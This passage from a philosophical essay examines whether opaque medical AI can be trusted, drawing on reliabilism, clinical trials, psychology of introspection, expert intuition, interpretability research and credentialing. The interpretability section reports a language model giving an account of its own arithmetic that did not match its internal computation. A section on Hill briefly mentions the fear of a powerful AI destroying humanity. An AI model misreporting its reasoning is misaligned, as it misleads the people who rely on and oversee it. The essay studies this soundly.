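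Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that some of these errors are just bad luck. He proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If it makes the same error in independent runs, the fault is probably systematic, and researchers have to look for its source. This test may work for a simulation with random elements, but a trained classifier normally gives the same label for the same photograph, so nearly all its mistakes would look systematic rather than unlucky.

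Durán argues more convincingly that rejecting a system over a single serious error demands a certainty that no method can offer. The same rule would disqualify every experienced dermatologist. But Humphreys is surely right that severity should count, and a hospital can take account of it by reporting how many cancers the system missed as well as its overall accuracy.

### A record from somewhere else

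In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software that had a good record on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity became too large for the software to store.

Medical AI can fail in the same way when it moves between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

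Duede explains why a neural network that scores well on tests may still be unreliable. Developers usually test a network on examples set aside from the same collection they trained it on. They can often train many networks that score equally well on this test but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases can also be common in total even if each kind is rare, and a test set will include only some of them. If engineers could see what each network had learned, they might discard the ones that would fail elsewhere, but opacity usually prevents this. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, though not because of test accuracy alone.

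Durán ties each claim of reliability to the conditions under which the system proved reliable. If a face-recognition system worked well before the pandemic and people then started wearing masks, we should suspend our confidence in it until the masks come off or someone adapts the system. This is sensible when the change is obvious, but a clinic that buys a new camera or starts to see older patients may not realise that anything relevant has changed.

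The practical remedy is for each hospital to test the classifier again on its own patients. It can run the classifier for a few months without acting on the results, and compare them with its doctors' diagnoses and the laboratory's findings. This takes time, and the arithmetic of 300 cases applies again in each hospital, but nobody needs to understand the classifier to run the test.

### The patients behind the average

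A good average can also conceal poor results for some patients within a single hospital. Suppose 95 percent of the patients belong to a majority group and 5 percent to a minority, and a model is right for 96.8 percent of the majority but only 60 percent of the minority. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 96.8% + 0.05 × 60% = 91.96% + 3% ≈ 95%.

Among 10,000 patients, the model is wrong about 304 of the 9,500 in the majority and 200 of the 500 in the minority. Minority patients are 5 percent of the total but suffer about 40 percent of the errors. A buyer who looked only at average accuracy would prefer this model to one that was right for 94 percent of patients in each group.

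According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that we can detect bias by looking at how a system's results are distributed, without any explanation of how it works. She is right, and one way to do this is to report accuracy for each group, but the test has to include enough patients from each one. If a minority makes up 5 percent of patients, a test on 1,000 people would include only 50 of them. If the model were right about 30 of those 50, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent.

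Somebody must also think to check the group. Skin colour and sex are obvious choices, but a model might do badly on patients with a particular combination of illnesses, or on those whose photographs came from one clinic. A developer who cannot see what the model relies on has fewer clues about which groups to check.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But the researchers discovered that a more readable model, trained on the same records, had learned that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of dying, and the network had learned the same pattern. Rich Caruana and colleagues made the case famous in a 2015 paper.

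Pneumonia patients with asthma did do better than many others, because doctors knew they were in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made its prediction of low risk true. The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use, and Caruana's group later argued for accurate models that doctors could read and correct.

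People often compare the pneumonia model with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier's shortcut is easier to catch, because the classifier goes wrong as soon as someone shows it a husky in the snow. The pneumonia model would have kept passing tests on the hospital's records, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often.

London replies that the model wasn't biased, because it correctly estimated who would die *given the usual care*. He says the mistake would have been to treat this as an estimate of who needed care, and the remedy is to work out what the data can be used to estimate and use the model only for that. I think he is right, but someone has to notice the difference between the two estimates, and in this case people noticed because they could read the model. A trial would probably have revealed the problem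 too, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatic patients home.

An easier check that works on an opaque model is to add asthma to a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk goes down. Researchers can do this without knowing how the model works internally, but they must already suspect that it mishandles asthma.

### When nobody can check the answer

All of these replies assume that somebody eventually finds out the right answer. Researchers can often do this for protein structures, and they could compare AlphaFold2's predictions with structures worked out in the laboratory. They can do it for only some moles, because laboratories examine the ones that surgeons remove, and patients usually keep the moles that the classifier clears. If one of those is a melanoma, the mistake is discovered only if the patient returns and someone connects the new diagnosis with the old result.

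A track record is harder to establish in the dose-AI example, because a patient receives one dose of chemotherapy and nobody observes how she would have done on another. The developers could compare the system's doses with the ones oncologists chose, but this would measure agreement with oncologists, and the test would count a better dose than the doctor's as an error. A score like this can't show that a machine is better than the experts who supplied the answers, and if the experts share a mistake, the machine can score well by repeating it.

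Durán and Formanek accept that data are sometimes too scarce for proper validation. In climate science, for example, they say the justification for a simulation comes largely from expert knowledge, and they insist that this doesn't mean accepting weaker standards. But they have already described expert knowledge as a weak source of justification for most simulations. Where nobody can check the answers, their theory relies on human experts, and that is where an independent record would have been most useful.

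Sometimes the problem is the labels used to train and score a system. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions, and claimed it could identify criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as a sign that the original result was sound.

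Durán (2026) uses this case in *Beyond Transparency* to show that a high score does not make a system reliable. He now sorts the evidence for reliability into three types: the system's technical performance, how well it embodies established scientific concepts and methods, and whether scientists and others accept it after debate and attempts to replicate its results. The face classifier has only the first type. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the shape of a mouth does not represent.

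Durán's verdict is obviously correct here, but it was easy to reach because everyone knew the network used only faces. When a model draws on thousands of items in a medical record, experts may not know which ones affect its output, so they can't judge whether its basis makes scientific sense. If they reject it for that reason, computational reliabilism requires explanation after all. If they accept it, they are relying mainly on its score. Durán says the importance of each kind of evidence depends on the context, which is reasonable but doesn't help a hospital decide what to do.

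### Breast screening in Sweden

Trials that follow patients avoid some of these difficulties, and one of the largest so far is the MASAI trial of breast screening, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the first, AI software rated the risk of cancer in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. In the second group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden.

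In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other. False alarm rates were nearly the same, at 1.5 and 1.4 percent, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do with AI support.

Finding more cancers does not show how many the radiologists and the software missed, so the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening. The results, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial aimed only to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it succeeded.

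In a 2019 study of 2,652 stored mammograms, an earlier version of the same software scored an AUC of 0.84, against an average of 0.81 for 101 radiologists. About a quarter of those mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening. Based on these scores, the software seemed about as good as a typical radiologist, but nobody could have predicted from them that radiologists working with it would find 29 percent more cancers.

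Buijsman's main objection to relying on accuracy is that people usually make the final decision and often use accurate advice badly. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without help they were right 55.5 percent of the time. With advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, they scored 53.9 percent, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the AI's answer was different. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with help from an AI. Those whose AI was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

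Neither experiment involved doctors, but both show that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the people using it. Buijsman presents this as an objection to London, among others. It is a good objection to installing a system on the basis of its test scores, but London asked for trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under usual care, and MASAI is that kind of trial.

A clinic that uses the same software in the same way therefore has good reason to rely on it, even though nobody can say exactly why it gives a particular mammogram a high score. The case is weaker for a clinic with different patients, since MASAI tested one system on one type of mammography machine in one country. It is weaker still for a clinic that wants the software to clear women by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

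## Are human experts as opaque as AI systems?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the reasons people give for a judgment are often not what produced it. Most patients would probably assume that the radiologists in the MASAI trial, unlike the software, could say why a mammogram worried them. The radiologists could no doubt have given reasons, but if experts are like other people, those reasons were often not the real basis for their judgments. In that case, patients have always accepted judgments whose real basis nobody knows, and it seems unfair to object only when the judgment comes from a machine.

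### Stockings and detergent

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence in 1977. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone said it had made no difference.

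In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were chosen to influence later answers, so that a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

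People also believed they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how strongly readers said the passage had affected them, but 86 percent of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact.

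Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own judgments by reporting what would plausibly cause them, not by looking inward. The best evidence is that people who had only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, and made the same mistakes. Since the readers had no access to the participants' minds, the participants probably didn't find their reasons by introspection.

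The studies have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted some of them. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they asked for explanations afterwards. They didn't claim that people are never right about their own thinking, and critics soon replied that a fresh analysis of one related study showed people did have some access to it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes behind it. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the weave and settled on the fourth pair without knowing that its position had influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it wouldn't reassure a patient, who wants to know about this kind of hidden influence.

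### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's method could show that a group was wrong about its reasons, but seldom that a particular person was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen picture across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden duplicate to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

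People noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterward, raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Participants explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited features that only that face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices.

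Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

Unlike diagnosing a melanoma, choosing a jam has no right answer, no important consequences, and no training behind it. A dermatologist would presumably notice being handed back the wrong photograph. The experiments do show that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of what produced a judgment, since people can give one for a choice they never made. They don't show that expert judgments are bad, or even that experts' explanations are usually false.

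### How to tell a male chick from a female

Some experts offer no explanation for their decisions. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, because the males eat feed and will never lay eggs. The difference is a swelling about the size of a pinhead, which the sexer exposes by pressing on the chick's rear end. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy, looking at each one for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases sexers claim to have no idea how they decide, and just see a male or a female.

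Tacit knowledge is a skill that someone exercises reliably without being able to state the rules behind it. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Tacit knowledge and the stocking study show different things, though they are often cited together as proof that people are opaque. Shoppers in the stocking study gave false explanations for worthless judgments. Chick sexers make excellent judgments that they can't explain, so only their case is a good precedent for accepting an accurate classifier that nobody can explain.

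For almost two decades, Biederman had looked on and off at a set of photographs from 1941 without finding any difference between male and female chicks. To find out what the sexers saw, he and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the swelling bulged outward in males and was flat or concave in females.

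They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Before instruction, the novices scored 60.5 percent on classifying 18 pictures, only a little better than guessing. Those who read the sheet then scored 84 percent. A comparison group took the test twice without the sheet, and its score fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals scored 72 percent on the same pictures, which were originally chosen to illustrate rare and difficult types.

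The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterward, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This is good evidence that the sheet described something close to what the professionals were doing, even though none of them remembered seeing such a diagram during training.

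Reading the instructions for a minute didn't make anyone a professional chick sexer. The professionals were used to live birds and disliked working from pictures, and they said it took them months to reach 95 percent accuracy and several years to learn all the rare types. But the experiment shows that a skill can be explained even when the expert can't explain it. Researchers who watched and questioned Carlson worked out much of what he couldn't have told them unprompted, and they described it in ordinary words such as "round" and "flat". If the features that a neural network relies on have no names, though, researchers might not be able to write similar instructions for it.

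The way chick sexers learned gives more support to defenders of opaque AI. They sorted live birds while experts checked the results, and when colleagues disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to look at its sex organs. Developers train a classifier in a similar way, by giving it thousands of examples and correcting its errors.

### When to trust an intuition nobody can explain

If an expert can't say what he noticed, our trust in him has to rest on something other than his reasons. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked together on what that should be. Kahneman was famous for documenting the errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed.

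They start from the idea that intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse who feels that a baby is ill has picked up a cue that reminds her, without her noticing, of other babies who turned out to be ill. She can only do this if two conditions hold:

- The environment has high validity, which means that there are stable relationships between the cues and what happens next.
- She has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

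Fire commanders and nurses usually meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already be reflected in it. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. In a study lasting about 15 years, highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence is a poor guide, because intuitions feel the same whether or not they come from skill. They also warn that a person can be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud.

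Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, a predictable environment and good feedback to learn from, don't require the expert to explain anything. In that respect, they support the argument for opaque AI. If we trust a nurse's unexplained hunch because she learned under those conditions, we should at least consider trusting a machine that did the same.

Some AI tasks meet the conditions well. A mole's appearance is clearly related to whether it is cancerous, and a laboratory can test whether it is. In training, a classifier is corrected immediately on every image, while a dermatologist may never learn what became of a mole he left alone. But the classifier also gets no feedback on such moles if its developers collected only images of moles that surgeons had removed.

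Hiring is a much less promising field for expert intuition. It isn't obvious what counts as a good hire, and a company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. An experienced recruiter's intuition is therefore suspect, and so is a program trained on the recruiter's past decisions, although it can screen a million applicants.

Kahneman and Klein think algorithms can be worth using even in unpredictable environments. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. When cues are weak, people miss them or use them inconsistently, while a formula weighs them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein therefore favour algorithms for deciding on personal loans,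 a task that gives human intuition few reliable cues. But the formula will still often be wrong, so outperforming a human expert doesn't show that a machine deserves trust if the expert didn't deserve any.

They also list what an algorithm needs, including an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. These requirements matter more for a neural network than for a nurse, because a network can learn a cue that is valid only in its training data. The husky classifier had plenty of practice and perfect feedback, but it learned a regularity in how people had photographed the animals.

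Feedback can mislead humans too. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. The pneumonia model went wrong in a similar way, because it also learned from outcomes that doctors had changed.

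### Do patients understand their doctors?

If unexplained judgment is so common among experts, it's odd that people complain about it mainly in machines. One explanation is that patients don't realise how little they know about how doctors think.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested this with a standard technique from psychology. They asked people to rate their understanding of a process, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. People who overrated their understanding tend to notice when they try to explain. In Cadario (2020), an earlier version of the work, people rated their understanding of how a doctor examines skin scans for cancer at 5.08 on a scale from 1 to 7 before trying to explain it, and at 4.52 afterward. For an algorithm, the ratings were 3.99 and 3.83. People first thought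 they understood the doctor much better, but their rating for the doctor fell more than three times as much.

The psychologists Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner reported a similar illusion in 2022. They suggested that it arises because people project their own way of making a decision onto other humans more readily than onto algorithms. A patient imagines herself looking at the mole and feels she has a fair idea of what the dermatologist is doing.

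The illusion affects behaviour. In one experiment by Cadario and colleagues, people rated their likelihood of using an algorithm at 4.61 on average, against 5.18 for a doctor. A simple picture of how each made the diagnosis nearly eliminated the difference, with ratings of 5.31 and 5.32. The researchers then bought Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. The version saying that the app compared a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles got clicks from 6.36 percent of viewers, against 3.29 percent for one saying only that it checked moles.

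Cadario and colleagues regard this as good news because it suggests an easy way to overcome resistance to useful technology. I am less sure, because a sentence about shape, size and colour doesn't let anyone tell a good classifier from a bad one, and a network may not be using those features in a way a person would recognise. The advertisement may have made people as comfortable with the app as they already were with doctors, with no better justification. The finding is still evidence against the claim that patients rightly trust doctors because they understand how doctors decide. Patients mostly don't understand this, so the reasons for trusting doctors must be different.

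### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, drew a more general conclusion in 2019. Critics who demand that AI systems reveal how they work are asking for something that no human decision-maker can provide. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

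1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So that concern is mistaken.

The evidence for the first line of argument, as described above, is that the reasons people give after a decision often don't match what happened in their heads. The second line assumes that we are content with human decision-makers as they are, so any degree of transparency good enough for them is good enough for a machine.

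Zerilli and his colleagues still expect AI systems to explain their decisions, but they think it is enough to give the kind of explanations that people give each other, such as "the application failed because the applicant's income was too low". Zerilli has since suggested that such explanations are good enough if they let us predict the system's other decisions at least as well as a person's reasons let us predict that person's. This test is sensible, and researchers could carry it out, but the philosopher Uwe Peters, who opposes the argument, knew of no study that had made the comparison.

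The double-standard argument is weaker against critics who are also dissatisfied with human decision-makers. Courts and employers have long tried to make human decisions less arbitrary, and someone who wants judges to explain their sentences more fully can consistently ask the same of software. Showing a double standard requires an actual case in which a critic accepts from a person what she rejects from a machine. Many people do accept unexplained judgments from a dermatologist that they would reject from software, which leaves the question of whether they have a good reason to treat the two differently.

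### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

Peters rejects the first line of argument. He accepts that human explanations can be false when people give them, but thinks giving a reason is also a kind of promise. Suppose a recruiter turns down an applicant and says he lacked relevant work experience, when she was actually put off by his photograph. If she hires someone with no experience the next day, her colleagues will want to know why. To avoid this, she will probably start to pay attention to experience. Her stated reason was false at first, but giving it leads her to act on it, so it becomes a better guide to what she will do next.

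Peters contrasts this with the programs that many developers use to explain an opaque system. These programs usually change the inputs and check how the output changes, and they have no effect on the system itself. He imagines a system that predicts who will commit another crime and relies on ethnicity, while the explaining program, because of a correlation in the records, wrongly gives age as the reason. The system will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices, no matter how often the program gives this explanation.

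Some experimental evidence supports his view of people. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who had explained a choice they never made tended to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, researchers gave people false feedback about their answers to a political question. Many adopted the view they had supposedly expressed, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

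Peters's reply works for experts only if they can act on the reasons they give and other people can notice when they don't. Neither is certain. A dermatologist who says that a ragged border worried him can't easily make his judgement depend on borders from then on if he recognises melanomas the way he recognises faces. His patient sees him once and has no other cases to compare. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly do what their reasons imply, but it might also mean that few people are checking. Sticking to a bad reason also makes a recruiter easier to predict without improving her decisions, and in the follow-up experiments people became consistent with a mistake that a researcher had planted.

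His second argument applies more directly to experts. A doctor's snap judgments may be opaque now, but they often began as deliberate reasoning that she learned in medical school and repeated until it became automatic. Her profession had examined and approved that reasoning, whereas a network finds its own correlations. This may well be true of a doctor who prescribes a standard drug without thinking. It is much less plausible for chick sexers, who learned from corrected examples without anyone telling them the rule. Dermatologists, who start with a checklist and come to rely on recognition, seem to be somewhere in between.

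Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than those of AI systems. That is enough to refute the claim that they never are, but it does not show whether they are in dermatology. His claim also applies to machines as they were built at the time, and developers could train a system so that its explanations do influence its decisions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

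Hill attacks the second line of the argument instead. He is willing to suppose that humans and machines are equally transparent, and says the important difference is what their opaque processes are likely to do. Human minds developed slowly in similar environments, so their hidden workings are roughly the same across people, and we have long experience of where they go wrong. AI systems vary widely and change fast. He mentions the fear that a powerful AI might pursue a harmless-sounding goal by destroying humanity, which no human decision-maker would do. His less dramatic worry is that an opaque system will develop new forms of racial discrimination that people don't know to look for.

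If Hill is right, the illusion that Bonezzi and his colleagues found is less foolish than it looks. A patient who projects her own way of thinking onto her dermatologist is wrong to believe that she knows how he diagnoses melanoma. But she may be right to assume many other things about him, for example that he won't mistake a sticker for a tumour or change his answer because someone turned the photograph sideways. She has no such background knowledge about the classifier, and the patch that made image classifiers label pictures as toasters suggests that she would be unwise to make the same assumptions about it.

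Hill's argument depends on a system's mistakes being unfamiliar and on transparency being the right remedy. Whether the mistakes are unfamiliar varies from system to system. A mole classifier that is no longer updated is in one way more stable than any dermatologist, since it never gets tired and always gives the same label to the same image. It can only output a few labels, so it can't do anything as strange as the systems that worry Hill most. People can also learn where a particular machine fails by using it for long enough. Hill admits that a single kind of AI, observed over a long time, might not differ from us in any relevant way. Transparency may not be the right remedy either. If the trouble is that we don't know how a system will fail, we could look inside it, but we could also test it on many more kinds of cases. Transparency is essential only for failures that nobody would think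 to test for.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They say algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than humans in two kinds of situations, and apply this to automated transport. Driving makes their conclusion attractive. When a driver runs a stop sign and says he was looking at his phone, we know what went wrong and how to prevent it. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign because graffiti made its software misclassify the sign, it would be true but unhelpful to say that the car didn't detect a stop sign. Engineers would need to know what in the image caused the error, which is far more than we ask of the driver.

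A stricter standard of this kind makes sense only if engineers can get a deeper explanation and it would help someone fix or limit the system. Otherwise it amounts to a ban on opaque systems, including ones safer than human drivers.

### Can researchers read the machine?

Engineers can investigate a neural network in ways that nobody could investigate a dermatologist. They have a complete record of its internal numbers, can run it on the same input as often as they like, and can change one part to see what happens to the output. But the numbers don't mean anything on their own, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they represent.

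In research published in March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a substitute for parts of one of its language models from components that were easier to interpret. The researchers traced how these components influenced one another as the model answered a question, then checked their account by altering the original model. In one test the model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

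The model's explanation resembled those Nisbett and Wilson found in people. It was a plausible, culturally familiar account of how people generally do such sums, and it didn't match what had happened. But the researchers could find out what the model had done. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare the choices of dozens of people to detect that the position of the stockings influenced them, and they still couldn't say why.

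In another test, closer to medicine, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abnormal liver results, and asked the model what else to find out about her. They found components inside the model that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that their description had not named. When they suppressed those components, the model suggested a question suited to a different illness. This is much better evidence that the diagnosis influenced the answer than any explanation a model, or a doctor, could give of their own reasoning.

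Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for short prompts, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing, and a person needed several hours to make sense of the result. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features in a network. The tool did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and the team decided to spend less time on it.

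Work on specialised medical models may matter more to patients. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments. In this case the network had learned something that people could put into words, and other scientists can now investigate fragment length as a sign of the disease without using the model. It's a small success, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in announcing it.

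Results like these are evidence against the idea that neural networks are opaque because of their nature and ours. As Zednik expected, people can understand some of a network's workings by studying it. But these results don't yet allow a hospital to find out why a classifier called a particular mole benign. A supplier could look for the features that most often lead to that label and show them to dermatologists, much as Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson's circles. If the dermatologists didn't recognise a feature, the supplier could remove it from the network and see which moles got a different label.

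## Can an AI system be credentialed as professionals are?

Ross wants to certify opaque AI systems much as institutions certify doctors. A licence lets people with no medical knowledge identify those who have it, and the institutions that grant licences can take them away from doctors who turn out to be incompetent.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed process reliabilism, also worked out what a layperson can learn from a credential. His 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* is about a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own to fall back on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help her choose:

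- (A) the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- (B) the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- (C) appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- (D) evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- (E) the experts' past track records

A mole classifier that outputs only a label provides no arguments for it, though a chatbot can generate many. Agreement from other classifiers is weak evidence that the label is correct if they were all trained on the same photographs.

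A machine can have a track record as easily as a person can. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust, but he had to explain how she could check answers in a field she doesn't understand. He argued that a question too hard for her now can be easy later. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A novice could check an eclipse program in the same way.

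Credentials extend this evidence to people who have no record yet. Goldman argues that if a few proven experts train others, the trainees plausibly have similar knowledge and methods. A newly qualified dermatologist may have made very few diagnoses, but her patients can rely on the record of the profession that trained her. On Goldman's account, certifiers pass a trainee when she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows the basic facts of the field.

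An opaque classifier can meet only part of this standard. Examiners can check its answers, but they can't tell whether it uses their methods, and it probably doesn't. A certificate for the classifier therefore adds little evidence beyond its test results. A dermatologist's licence, by contrast, is some reason to expect her to handle a case her examiners never thought of, because they know how she learned to approach new cases.

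Human credentials can also be worth less than they appear. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful, even though the profession took credentials seriously. A layperson would have had trouble finding this out, because the people awarding the credentials also overestimated that expertise.

### When the developer is also the salesman

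The company that sells a classifier has commercial interests to protect, even though the classifier itself has no career at stake. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Hardwig held that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He noted that these suspicions matter less between experts. Other physicists will discover a colleague's bias because they can test her arguments instead of just accepting them.

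When a system is opaque to everyone, a hospital's own specialists can't evaluate its reasoning either, so they have as much reason as a patient to ask who tested it. For example, Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, reported that its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had started using the model, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

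This could have happened without anyone at Epic lying. A developer chooses which patients to test on, what counts as a correct answer and which results to publish, and each choice can make a product look better. Specialists can make up for not seeing the reasoning by testing the product themselves, as the Michigan researchers did, but only if they have access to it and enough patients. A layperson who hears that a company's software is as good as a doctor has neither the access nor the patients to check the claim.

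### What a medical licence certifies

A British dermatologist spends five or six years at medical school and about eight more in supervised posts, taking examinations along the way. Her supervisors watch her with patients and gradually let her do more on her own. The General Medical Council, which keeps the register of doctors, expects her to recognise the limits of her competence and work within them. She has regular appraisals and must renew her licence every five years. A tribunal can suspend her or remove her from the register.

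The examinations sample only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but her years of supervision would probably have shown if she knew the textbook and panicked at a bedside. Her examiners also take for granted that she can recognise a photograph of a ruler and will notice when a patient is crying, because people who get through medical school can do these things. Hill's point about the familiarity of human minds applies here. Examiners can test so little because they know roughly how the rest of a person works.

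### A certificate that Boeing helped to write

A credential's value also depends on who does the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone and the agency didn't have the staff to do everything itself.

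The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about the aircraft didn't know this, so MCAS was left out of the pilots' manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A US House committee had already reported that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure while doing certification work.

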